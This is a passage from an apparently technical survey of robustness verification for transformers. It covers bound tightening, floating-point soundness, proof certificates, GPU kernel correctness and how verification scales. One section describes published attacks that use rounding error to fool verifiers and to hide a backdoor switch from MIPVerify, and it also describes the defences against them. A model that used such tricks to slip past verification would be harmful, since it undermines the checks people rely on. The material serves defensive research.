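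| Six layers | 1.8 times the radius | 3.6 times the radius |
| TinyBERT | not given separately | about 2.7 times the radius |

These are the best cases, and Liu and colleagues show the typical gains only in plots. The gains grew with depth, as one would expect if errors compound. The rule-based version did worse than the baseline on a few tasks, and the tuned version did worse on one.

Huang and colleagues (2026) developed two ways to adjust the planes. One interpolates between planes from earlier work. The other encloses the product between two quadratic surfaces, then uses planes tangent to them. Moving the point of contact gives a different valid plane, so the point's position can serve as the tunable number. Both methods verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and their advantage in computing ranges grew as the models got deeper.

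For a single product, a method that uses only the ranges of q and k can't find a better lower plane than the best mixture of the two in the table, because every valid lower plane over the rectangle of possible q and k lies on or below some such mixture. The corresponding limit holds for upper planes. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to split the ranges or use the fact that q and k depend on the same words.

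### What the tuning costs

Average times per task on SST were:

| Model | Baseline | Rule-based version | Tuned version | Tuned version vs baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s | 96 times |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 14.7 s | 87 times |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s | 97 times |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s | 86 times |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s | 65 times |

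On Yelp, the tuned version took 33 to 84 times as long as the baseline. Each tuning step repeats the whole bound computation and takes about as long as one baseline pass, so the ratio is roughly the number of steps. The ratio doesn't grow with depth, but tuning slows the one-layer SST model almost as much as the others while barely tightening its bounds. The rule-based version is at most 1.7 times slower than the baseline, which makes it a reasonable default.

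Some of the tuning time looks avoidable. Liu and colleagues followed three Yelp problems for 1,000 steps each. In the first, the bound on the margin became positive after about 100 steps but took about 600 to match the baseline's bound, because the slopes started at random values. Starting with α = 0 everywhere, which Liu and colleagues list as future work, would match the baseline from the beginning. In another problem, the baseline failed, and tuning completed the proof after about 800 steps.

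A smaller test on the three-layer SST model did start from zero. It kept the radius fixed and compared the lower bounds on the margin. After 100 steps, tuning the planes had raised the bound by only 0.46 percent on average. A better softmax bound raised it by 1.18 percent without tuning, and the two together raised it by 1.61 percent. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains because the two methods remove different errors. These gains are much smaller than you would expect from a factor of 3.6 in the radius, possibly because the old bounds are already fairly accurate at a small radius.

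### Bounding the softmax in one piece

The softmax bound in that test comes from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The step-by-step method of Shi and colleagues replaces a curve with a straight line or plane at nearly every step. Wei and colleagues instead derive one curved lower bound and one curved upper bound for the whole softmax, then draw a single plane tangent to each. These planes are also valid bounds, because the lower bound curves upwards (it is convex), so any tangent plane lies below it, and the upper bound curves downwards, so any tangent plane lies above it. Ordinary bound propagation can then use the planes.

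Wei and colleagues derive two families of such curves, one from the same exponentials and reciprocal as before and one from the logarithm of a softmax weight. This logarithm is minus the log-sum-exp of the score differences, and log-sum-exp is a convex function. They prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the upper bound from the first family, which is at least as tight as the older linear bound. For the lower bounds, they prove the same order when there are only two scores. With more scores, the log-sum-exp lower bound is usually tighter than the first family's, but not always.

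The earlier sentence with two positions shows how large the difference can be. One score is 0 and the other, s, lies in [−1, 1]. With tangents at s = 0, the log-sum-exp bounds on the attention weight are

0.443 + 0.222s ≤ e^s/(e^s + 1) ≤ 0.556 + 0.231s.

The weight therefore lies between 0.222 and 0.787. The true range is 0.269 to 0.731, and the step-by-step method gave 0.006 to 2.69.

Wei and colleagues tested the planes on three networks with self-attention that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on a transformer trained on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The earlier linear bounds in their comparison combine the best parts of those by Shi and colleagues and by Bonaert and colleagues. The shares of inputs certified were:

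| Model | Accuracy | Radius (p = ∞) | Earlier linear bounds | Best new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 89.2% | 6/256 | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| MNIST, medium | 98.2% | 6/256 | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| MNIST, large | 99% | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| SST-2 transformer | 74% | 0.10 | 45.0% | 47.2% |

The last row shows one of the best results on SST-2, where the gain never exceeded 2.2 percentage points and disappeared at small radii. Softmax errors may matter less in that model than errors from other operations. No variant was best everywhere. On MNIST, running all four kinds of bounds certified 2,628 of 4,500 cases, while the best kind alone certified 2,572.

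*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general way to find linear bounds for functions of several variables, including softmax. On SST and Yelp transformers of various depths and widths, it certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of CROWN-BaF, the mixed scheme of Shi and colleagues, in a similar running time. It also certified robustness to changes in several words at once. If such gains are common, GaLileo improves bounds far more than tuning does for the running time added, but the 3.24 figure is again a best case.

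### The exact minimum over a box of scores

Verification usually requires only a lower bound on the margin, not every attention weight. In the margin, each weight is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the values and the later layers. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of this weighted sum, given a range for each score and a fixed coefficient for each position.

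The sum is an average of the coefficients, weighted by the exponentials of the scores. Raising one score pulls the average towards that position's coefficient. This lowers the average only if the coefficient is smaller than the average of the others, so each score can be set to one end of its range to minimize the sum. At the minimum, positions with small coefficients have their highest scores and positions with large coefficients have their lowest. After sorting the positions by coefficient, the verifier only has to find where to switch from highest to lowest. With K positions there are K + 1 possible switch points, so it computes K + 1 averages instead of checking all 2^K combinations of endpoints.

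For example, let three positions have coefficients 0, 1 and 4, and let every score lie in [−1, 1]:

| Positions with the highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.67 |
| First | 0.53 |
| First and second | 0.72 |
| All three | 1.67 |

The exact minimum is 0.53. If each weight is bounded separately, none can fall below 0.063, so the sum is at least 0.063 × (1 + 4) = 0.32. This bound is looser because it allows the second and third weights to be small at the same time, without accounting for how much weight the first can take.

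Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can return a tighter lower bound if it knows only the coefficients and the separate score ranges. Verifiers that use only this information therefore cannot improve on the softmax bound, but the bound on the whole network can still be loose. The scores all depend on the same input, so the combination of scores that gives the minimum may be impossible. The values vary too, so the coefficients are only lower bounds. The verifier also minimises separately for each query position, and there may be no single input that reaches every minimum.

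In tests, the method gained most where ordinary CROWN failed on most inputs. The simplest models cut a digit image into patches, apply one attention layer, and classify the result with a linear layer. For telling 0 from 1 at a radius of 0.03, the method raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20.3 to 77.8 percent with 16 patches, and from 46.5 to 92.5 percent with 49. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 3.3 to 12.9 percent, even at a smaller radius of 0.02.

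Rezazadeh and Davoodi also compared the method with tuned slopes and with branch and bound on 24 cases for each of two small attention blocks with four tokens:

| Method | Certified, width 16, radius 0.05 | Certified, width 32, radius 0.03 | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 12.5% | 8.3% | 0.16 to 0.19 s |
| α-CROWN | 50.0% | 25.0% | 1.5 to 1.8 s |
| Branch and bound, up to 600 s | 50.0% | 29.2% | 268 to 395 s |
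| CROWN with exact softmax step | 62.5% | 50.0% | 0.03 to 0.04 s |

The exact softmax step did better here than tuning with α-CROWN, which used thousands of times as much computation. On a larger block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more cases at a radius of 0.03 (41.0 percent, against 33.7 percent for the exact softmax step), but fewer at 0.05 (6.7 percent against 16.3 percent).

For a complete block with attention, a residual connection and a feed-forward part, the verifier computes both the ordinary CROWN bound and the new one, and keeps the tighter one for each rival class. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, this raised the share of all test images certified at a radius of 0.02 from 5.6 to 14.0 percent, and from 9.6 to 25.2 percent for a narrower model. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.01, the share rose from 0.4 to only 2.6 percent.

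Measurements on tiny networks suggest where the remaining error comes from. With one attention row, the bound after the exact softmax step was still 0.205 below the true minimum. Of this gap, 0.157 came from replacing the coefficients with lower bounds and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. In a test with a ReLU layer after attention, relaxing that layer loosened the bound by 0.625. All the models in the paper have a single block and no layer normalisation, so it is unclear how much the exact step would tighten the bound in a deeper transformer, where errors from earlier layers widen the score ranges.

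### Tighter ReLU ranges

A verifier can also tighten its bounds on the feed-forward parts of a transformer with modest extra computation. *DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) computes two pairs of linear bounds, based on different relaxations of the earlier ReLUs, and uses both to narrow the range of each later ReLU's input. This helps because the better relaxation isn't always known in advance. In the first section's example, z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), lower lines with slope 1 gave z ≥ −2, and lower lines with slope 0 gave z ≥ 0. A verifier that computes both bounds can keep the tighter one. The paper reports certified radii on transformers up to 4.68 times as large as the baseline's, in about twice the running time.

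The improvement factors in these papers are hard to compare, because each depends on how badly the baseline did on the models tested. A threefold gain would almost close the gap on the three-layer SST model of Shi and colleagues, where the limit from enumeration is 3.4 times the average certified radius, but it would leave most of the gap open on the three-layer Yelp model, where the limit is 15 times the radius. A common benchmark would help, but the original GaLileo code is not public, so Rezazadeh and Davoodi had to write their own version for comparison. On random score ranges, that version's bounds were looser than those of the exact softmax step but tighter than those of Wei and colleagues.

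### What faster kernels can buy

For a fixed relaxation, faster kernels only compute the same bounds sooner. Extra steps in the binary search for the certified radius add little precision, because ten halvings already locate the radius to within a thousandth of the starting interval's width.

Tuning can make better use of the time saved, because more steps usually tighten the bound. If kernels like Faith's, with matching kernels for the derivatives, made every step 2.6 times as fast, the tuned version of BuFFeT could take 2.6 times as many steps in the same time. With the same number of steps, it would need about 375 seconds for the six-layer SST model instead of 974, which is still 33 times the baseline's running time. Starting the tuning from the baseline's planes might save more time than faster kernels would, judging by the problem that needed 600 steps to catch up. Branch and bound benefits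 from speed in a similar way.

The speedup factor of 2.6 may not apply to these programs. Liu and colleagues' baseline took 0.06 seconds with one layer and 11.4 seconds with six, while the PyTorch verifier in the Faith tests took 9.1 and 37 seconds. Both are based on Shi and colleagues' code, so the two groups evidently measured different amounts of work.

Methods without tuning can use fast kernels more directly. The rule-based version of BuFFeT, the tangent planes of Wei and colleagues and the two-relaxation method in *DROWN* all add modest work to an ordinary bound computation. For example, in tests of Vertex-Softmax on full MNIST blocks, Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured 1.13 seconds per image for the combined verifier and 0.11 for plain CROWN. Of the 1.13 seconds, sorting the coefficients and computing the averages took about 0.0002, and nearly all the rest went into the ranges and linear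 bounds that the exact step needs as inputs. Faith and Scepter speed up this kind of computation.

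## Is a result computed on a GPU a proof?

A result computed on a GPU is usually not a proof in the strict sense. Bound propagation is sound in exact arithmetic, but a GPU rounds almost every number it computes. The verifier's code may also contain mistakes. Even a correct verdict holds only for the network as the verifier models it, while the deployed network may run on different hardware or in a different number format. Any of these three problems can invalidate a reported proof, and each needs a different remedy.

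### A false proof from rounding

Single-precision numbers have 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits. The next number after 1 is roughly 1.00000012, so a GPU has to round anything in between up or down. Suppose a verifier's lower bound on a margin is the sum of 1, 0.00000007, −1 and −0.0000001. The exact sum is −0.00000003, which proves nothing. On a GPU, the result depends on the order of the additions:

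| Order | Computed result |
|---|---|
| 1 + 0.00000007 − 1 − 0.0000001 | about +0.00000002 |
| 1 − 1 + 0.00000007 − 0.0000001 | about −0.00000003 |

In the first row, 1 + 0.00000007 rounds up to 1.00000012. This error is large enough to make the total positive, so the verifier would report a proof.

The order of additions is hard to predict on a GPU, which splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. The split depends on settings such as tile size, which Faith's tuner may choose differently for each type of GPU. In some kernels, blocks of threads add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order can change from one run to the next. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same parallel sum can run in exponentially many ways.

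By the standard worst-case estimate, adding n numbers in single precision causes a rounding error of at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 128 coefficients whose absolute values add up to 10, that is 0.00008, and the typical error is much smaller. Errors accumulate over many such sums, but they would normally remain too small to change a result with a margin of 0.5. They might change one with a margin of 0.000001. Tiny margins are common in verification. The binary search for the certified radius closes in on the point where the bound reaches zero, and the tuned version of BuFFeT stops as soon as its bound is positive.

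### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for false proofs by MIPVerify. This complete verifier translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a commercial solver. The targets were two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 images. The attack had three steps:

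1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness, so that darkening it by another 10⁻⁷ makes the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an input in the perturbation set with almost the smallest possible margin.
3. Make small random changes to that input, about 10⁻⁷ per pixel at a time, and keep those that lower the margin, until PyTorch misclassifies it.

Jia and Rinard repeated this for 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. They found misclassified inputs inside the supposedly safe region in 82 of 320 cases:

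| Convolution method | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution is faster than the other routines but has larger rounding errors, so the same weights gave different answers depending on which routine ran them. The failure rates are for images chosen so that the proof barely holds, and should be far lower for ordinary images.

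CROWN did better than MIPVerify. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images as robust but none of the darkened ones, whose true margin is almost zero. Because CROWN's bounds are loose, an input it certifies normally has some margin to spare. The same slack probably protects most results on trained transformers from rounding errors, since their certified radius is often less than half of the known upper limit. Tighter relaxations and branch and bound reduce this slack, so rounding matters more as verifiers improve.

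An attacker who can choose the weights can remove all the slack. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which one class always scores 10⁻⁷. They set the biases so that, in exact arithmetic, the other class never scores above zero in the perturbation set. All the earlier ReLUs are always active, so CROWN's relaxations are exact, and CROWN reported the network as robust. But for all five convolution methods, they found inputs for which rounding pushed the other class's score above 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ and limiting them to the range −2 to 2 makes the output look ordinary.

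Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor from MIPVerify using a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The deployed network adds the 1 last, so the result is 1. If the solver adds 1 to ω first, the sum rounds back to ω because double precision cannot represent ω + 1 at that size, and the result is 0. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 500 variants they generated, at each of 17 values of ω and with each of three solvers.

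Because a weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, another version spreads ω over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is about 2. This version fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92 percent of cases at the smallest ω and in every case at larger values.

They then added the switch to an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. Every test image is within 0.05 of an image that triggers the switch, so at a radius of 0.1 the network is vulnerable on 100 percent of test images. MIPVerify reported 4.38 percent, the same as for the network without the switch.

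Zombori and colleagues defend against the backdoor by changing every weight by a random relative amount of up to 10⁻⁹. Accuracy stays the same, but ω and −ω no longer cancel exactly. The backdoor stopped working in about half of the altered networks. In a network where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3 percent of test images. They expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

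### When the deployed network computes something else

A verifier that makes no rounding errors can still be wrong about a deployed network. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216. The exact answer is 1. In single precision, a GPU that adds the terms in this order gets 0, because 16,777,217 needs 25 bits of precision and the format has only 24. A GPU that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. If a result of 1 disables a backdoor, the verifier correctly finds that the backdoor is always disabled in exact arithmetic, but it is active on the first GPU. Someone who knows what hardware a network will run on could build in such a backdoor, and the network would behave normally everywhere else.

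The difference matters even without an attacker when the deployed model uses a shorter number format. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has 8 significant bits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4 percent, about 65,000 times as much as in single precision. A proof with a small margin for the single-precision model therefore guarantees little about the 16-bit version.

Jia and Rinard suggest that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. They also describe a way to remove the dependence on implementation by restricting the numbers in the network. If every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the total rounding error is below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of the additions. The network then gives the same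 answer on every machine. However, researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

### Rounding bounds outwards

Among GPU verifiers, GPUPoly addresses these attacks most directly. Müller and colleagues cite both papers and include rounding in their analysis. They replace each coefficient of a linear bound with an interval and use directed rounding, which rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. In the four-term sum above, 1 + 0.00000007 becomes the interval from 1 to 1.00000012. Subtracting 1 and then 0.0000001 leaves an interval from −0.0000001 to about 0.00000002. Its lower end is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of a false proof.

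GPUPoly also covers rounding errors in the deployed network. It moves the terms of every sum to the next representable number in the safe direction, so the bounds hold for any order of addition. But Jia and Rinard warn that an implementation that uses Winograd convolution or bfloat16 would either invalidate this kind of proof or require a different analysis.

All this doubles GPUPoly's memory use and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations. It also rules out standard matrix libraries, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own multiplication routine. The extra memory use would be a serious problem for transformers, where memory usually runs out first. A transformer version would also need safely rounded exponentials and reciprocals, which GPUPoly's networks don't use.

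Faith, auto_LiRPA and the multi-GPU work do not appear to round outwards. Müller and colleagues state that the GPU code for CROWN-IBP from two 2020 papers, one of them apparently the auto_LiRPA paper, is not sound under floating-point arithmetic. Faith is designed to reproduce the bounds of a PyTorch verifier, and PyTorch relies on standard matrix libraries, which cannot be used with directed rounding. The multi-GPU version by Vorobyov and Ilyushin presumably inherits auto_LiRPA's rounding errors, because its FSDP bounds match the single-GPU bounds to the last bit.

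A precaution that takes less computation is to accept a proof only if the margin exceeds some small threshold. This seems sensible for an ordinary trained network, but Jia and Rinard object that it guarantees nothing, because an attacker can scale the scores until the rounding error exceeds any fixed threshold.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

Outward rounding doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier. Proving the whole program correct would be the most thorough solution, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a large library for several platforms. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate, which is evidence that a much simpler program can check.

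For linear constraints, a certificate can be very short. Suppose a counterexample would have to satisfy all three of these conditions:

2x + y ≤ 1, −x ≤ 0, −y ≤ −2.

Multiplying the three constraints by 1, 2 and 1 and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so there is no counterexample. These three multipliers are the certificate. Finding them can take a solver a long time, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing such multipliers as exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the check. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

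Existing tools do not yet give results the full certainty of a proof. Marabou, a solver descended from Reluplex, can produce proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Another group has since written a checker and proved it correct, using one language for both, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes as the first of its kind for neural networks. Vehicle, which passes results from neural network solvers to proof assistants, still relies on the solvers being correct, as *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) acknowledges.

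In bound propagation, the slopes and plane weights could serve as the certificate. Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, so rounding errors or bugs in the search for slopes don't invalidate the result. A verifier could tune the slopes on a GPU for hundreds of steps in ordinary arithmetic, and a separate checker would repeat only the final computation with outward rounding. For a large transformer, even this step would take a lot of computation because the checker also has to confirm the ranges of the inner neurons. After branch and bound, it would have to check every final subproblem and confirm that together they cover the whole perturbation set.

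Certificates would also let the organisers of VNN-COMP check ACT's perfect score on the transformer benchmark directly.

### Proof assistants and their limits

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a framework for defining neural networks and proving facts about them in Lean, one such program. The framework includes interval and linear bounds and can check CROWN-style certificates. It can also run networks on a GPU, but Lean does not check the GPU code, NVIDIA's libraries or the order of floating-point sums. The project's documentation, *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, treats the GPU as a way to run a computation, not as part of its mathematical definition. A proof in TorchLean that FlashAttention (a widely used method for computing attention quickly) equals ordinary attention therefore applies only to the formula, and the GPU program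 could still contain a bug.

Other researchers have proved parts of a verifier correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modelled the core of the verifier VeRAPAk in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. They proved that its procedure for dividing the input region is correct and always finishes. The proof doesn't cover the interchangeable subroutines that verify each region.

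Proof assistants have bugs too. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in Lean, including in its central proof checker. In October 2026, Lean added four alternative checkers. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Users can now recheck a proof with all the checkers, so one programming mistake is unlikely to let a false proof through.

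### Are the GPU kernels correct?

Custom kernels such as Faith's introduce another source of error, data races. In a data race, two threads access the same memory location without synchronization and at least one writes to it, so the result depends on timing. If a race left one coefficient slightly too small, the verifier might report a property as proved when it hadn't been, and repeating the run might not reveal the error.

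Testing often misses such errors. In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) describe a race in one of the attention kernels in the FlashMLA library. The kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests. When they added a short delay at one point in the kernel to change the timing, 637 of the tests failed.

Kernels written by AI need particular care. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 machine-generated kernels that had already passed a public system's tests and found that 39.5 percent had errors that no numerical tolerance would make acceptable. Some kernels return a finite number where the correct answer is infinity. If the lower bound on a denominator reaches zero in a verifier, the upper bound on the quotient should be infinite and the verdict "unknown", but a kernel that returns a finite bound instead could lead to a false proof.

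TensorLean, which researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK announced in November 2026, proves GPU kernels correct. According to Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, a developer describes in Lean what a kernel should compute. TensorLean then analyses the kernel in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, and tries to prove four things:

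- The kernel has no data races.
- It always finishes.
- Its output is correct within a stated tolerance.
- It leaves all other memory unchanged.

The team checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel of FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4. TensorLean proved 83 of them correct, and the other 66 led the team to 38 bugs, 23 of them in FlashAttention. One was a data race in FlashAttention-4 that never appeared in 17,760 test runs. The team released its results on a website and in a code repository, and Wu and colleagues cite only the repository.

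SentryWard, a tool by Wu and colleagues, gives similar evidence on a different sample. It verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers and flagged 64 for possible errors, several of which developers have since confirmed and fixed. Some of these faults currently do no harm, for example because NVIDIA's compiler inserts the wait missing from one kernel. SentryWard checks each kernel for fixed input sizes and compares formulas in exact arithmetic, so unlike TensorLean it doesn't bound rounding errors. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) models PTX more generally and has so far proved simple versions of FlashAttention and matrix multiplication correct.

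These proofs are about code, not about what a trained network does. A kernel proven correct computes attention correctly for any queries, keys and values, including those of a classifier that labels "delightful" positive and "enjoyable" negative. A robustness proof, in turn, normally assumes that the deployed kernels compute the right formulas. Combining the two could give a guarantee about the deployed model. If a kernel proof limits the error in each attention output to some tolerance, a network verifier could widen its bounds by that amount at every layer and carry the wider bounds through to the margin. The robustness proof would then cover the kernel that actually runs, provided every other operation in the network had a similar guarantee.

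## How large a transformer can be verified today?

The largest text classifiers verified with bound propagation have roughly ten million weights and six layers, and the proofs cover changes to one word of the input. Current open-weight language models are hundreds to thousands of times larger. Guarantees exist for models of GPT-2's size and above, but they either use an estimate where a proof would need a bound or cover only a small part of what the model does.

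### The largest models so far

The table lists the largest transformers in the work described so far that verifiers have computed bounds for from input to output. The property being checked is always that the predicted class stays the same. The weight counts for the text models are approximate and include only the matrices inside the layers, because the perturbation starts after the embedding step.

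| Model | Weights | Layers | Input | What may change | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 16 image patches | every pixel, by up to 1/255 | one A10G |
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 1.6 million | 3 | up to 32 words | one or two words | one TITAN X |
| TinyBERT, Liu and colleagues | 4.6 million | 4 | SST and Yelp sentences | one word | two A6000s |
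| Largest model of Liu and colleagues | 9.4 million | 6 | SST and Yelp sentences | one word | two A6000s |

TinyBERT is the only pretrained language model in the table, but the six-layer model has twice as many weights in its layers. Feng and colleagues also tested Faith on six layers, using an A100, but with embeddings only a quarter as wide. The VNN-COMP driving benchmark contains larger networks with transformer parts, though only five of their inputs vary.

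Longer inputs are also harder to verify. Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran their exact softmax step on synthetic attention problems, with 600 trials for each length. It certified 18 percent of the trials with 4 tokens, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32 or more. Part of this drop comes from looser bounds, and part from the longer problems being less robust. The best attack left an average margin of 0.25 with 4 tokens but only 0.01 with 128.

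*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) takes a different approach, described below, and tests open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, about 400 to 7,400 times as many as the last model in the table. Some open-weight models are larger still.

### Results at the size of GPT-2

The smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a model this large. The inputs are eight tokens long, and every token may change at once, with each embedding entry moving by up to ε.

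Their method uses polynomial zonotopes, which keep the product of two noise symbols instead of enclosing it in an interval, as an ordinary zonotope must. This makes the attention scores much more precise, but the number of terms grows with every layer. When they carried these sets through a four-layer test model one layer at a time, the certified share fell to zero by the third layer.

They therefore replace all the earlier layers with a single linear function based on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, computed at the original text. An error term covers whatever the linear function misses. To save computation, they keep only 128 of the Jacobian's 6,144 columns for GPT-2 and add the rest to the error term.

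In the table below, the attention property holds if a given position keeps giving its largest attention weight to the same token. The "not refuted" column shows the share of cases in which an attack found no violation, which is an upper limit on the share any verifier could certify.

| Model and property | ε | Certified | Not refuted | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
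| GPT-2 small, attention in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), attention in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |
| GPT-2 small, next token among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 s |

The last row compares the predicted token with only 19 rivals. Over the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the certified share falls to 40 percent. Moving to GPT-2 medium roughly triples the model's size, but each input takes more than 100 times as long to verify.

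Only the first row is a proof in the usual sense. For later layers and for the next token, Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate the error term from sampled inputs and multiply the estimate by a safety factor, which is 2 for the GPT-2 next-token test. This doesn't guarantee a bound, because the largest error in the whole set can exceed the largest error in the sample by more than any fixed factor, though they describe all their certified results as sound. They also have a formula that does bound the error, but on the four-layer test model it gave values at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate before the safety factor. If they used the formula for GPT-2, probably few of the certificates would still hold.

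As supporting evidence, they attacked 150 texts at three radii each, and no attack succeeded in a certified case. This makes frequent errors unlikely but doesn't rule out errors, since a better attack might succeed.

### What complexity theory rules out

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the Reluplex paper proved this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

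It is easy to see how a ReLU network can contain such a puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let every input lie in [0, 1]. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

is 1 if the example clause is true and 0 if it is false. To discourage values between 0 and 1, add a penalty for each variable:

a − ReLU(2a − 1),

which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. Let the network's output be the sum of all m clauses minus all the penalties. The output can reach m only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving that it always stays below m therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would be one.

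For transformers, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Many verification problems have this form. For example, suppose an encoder should accept a text only if a value follows every key. A verifier then has to decide whether some text breaks this rule and the encoder accepts it anyway. The answer depends on what one assumes about the texts and the arithmetic:

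| Text length | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | More bits for longer texts (logarithmic growth) | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens | Any computable | Decidable, but NP-complete or harder |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer for every encoder, however long it runs. The proof constructs encoders that check whether a text describes a valid arrangement of tiles, because deciding whether such an arrangement exists is known to be undecidable. These encoders replace softmax with hardmax, which gives all the attention to the highest-scoring positions. With a fixed number of bits, a program can always find the answer, but NEXPTIME-hardness means that no algorithm can do so in polynomial time for every encoder. If the length of the text is limited, the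 complexity class depends on how the limit is written. In ordinary digits, a limit of one million takes only seven digits to write but allows texts a million symbols long, and the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete.

A real transformer runs in fixed-width arithmetic, usually with a maximum input length, so the undecidability results don't apply to it. In principle, one could check GPT-2 on every eight-token text, but there are about 4 × 10³⁷ of them, too many to check in practice.

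The hardness results don't show that any particular model is hard to verify either. They apply to classes of networks, and a class counts as hard if it contains some hard cases. A sentiment classifier isn't built to encode a logic puzzle, as the networks in the hardness proofs are, so it may be easier to verify. GPUPoly needed only milliseconds to analyze a residual network with a million neurons. A model could also be hard to verify for reasons unrelated to these theorems.

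The theorems also don't explain the size limit in the first table. Bound propagation takes polynomial time on every network because it is allowed to answer "unknown", and Sälzer and colleagues say that undecidability does not rule out such incomplete methods. In practice, loose bounds and memory stop these methods on large transformers long before exponential running time does. The theorems do rule out a tool that is sound, complete and fast for all transformers. A method for large models will have to exploit something about the particular model, or the developer will have to train the model to be easy to verify.

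### Simplified models

Published results are usually for transformers that differ from deployed ones, most importantly in layer normalisation. Shi et al. and Liu et al. both leave out the division by the standard deviation, because including it shrinks the certified radius to nearly zero.

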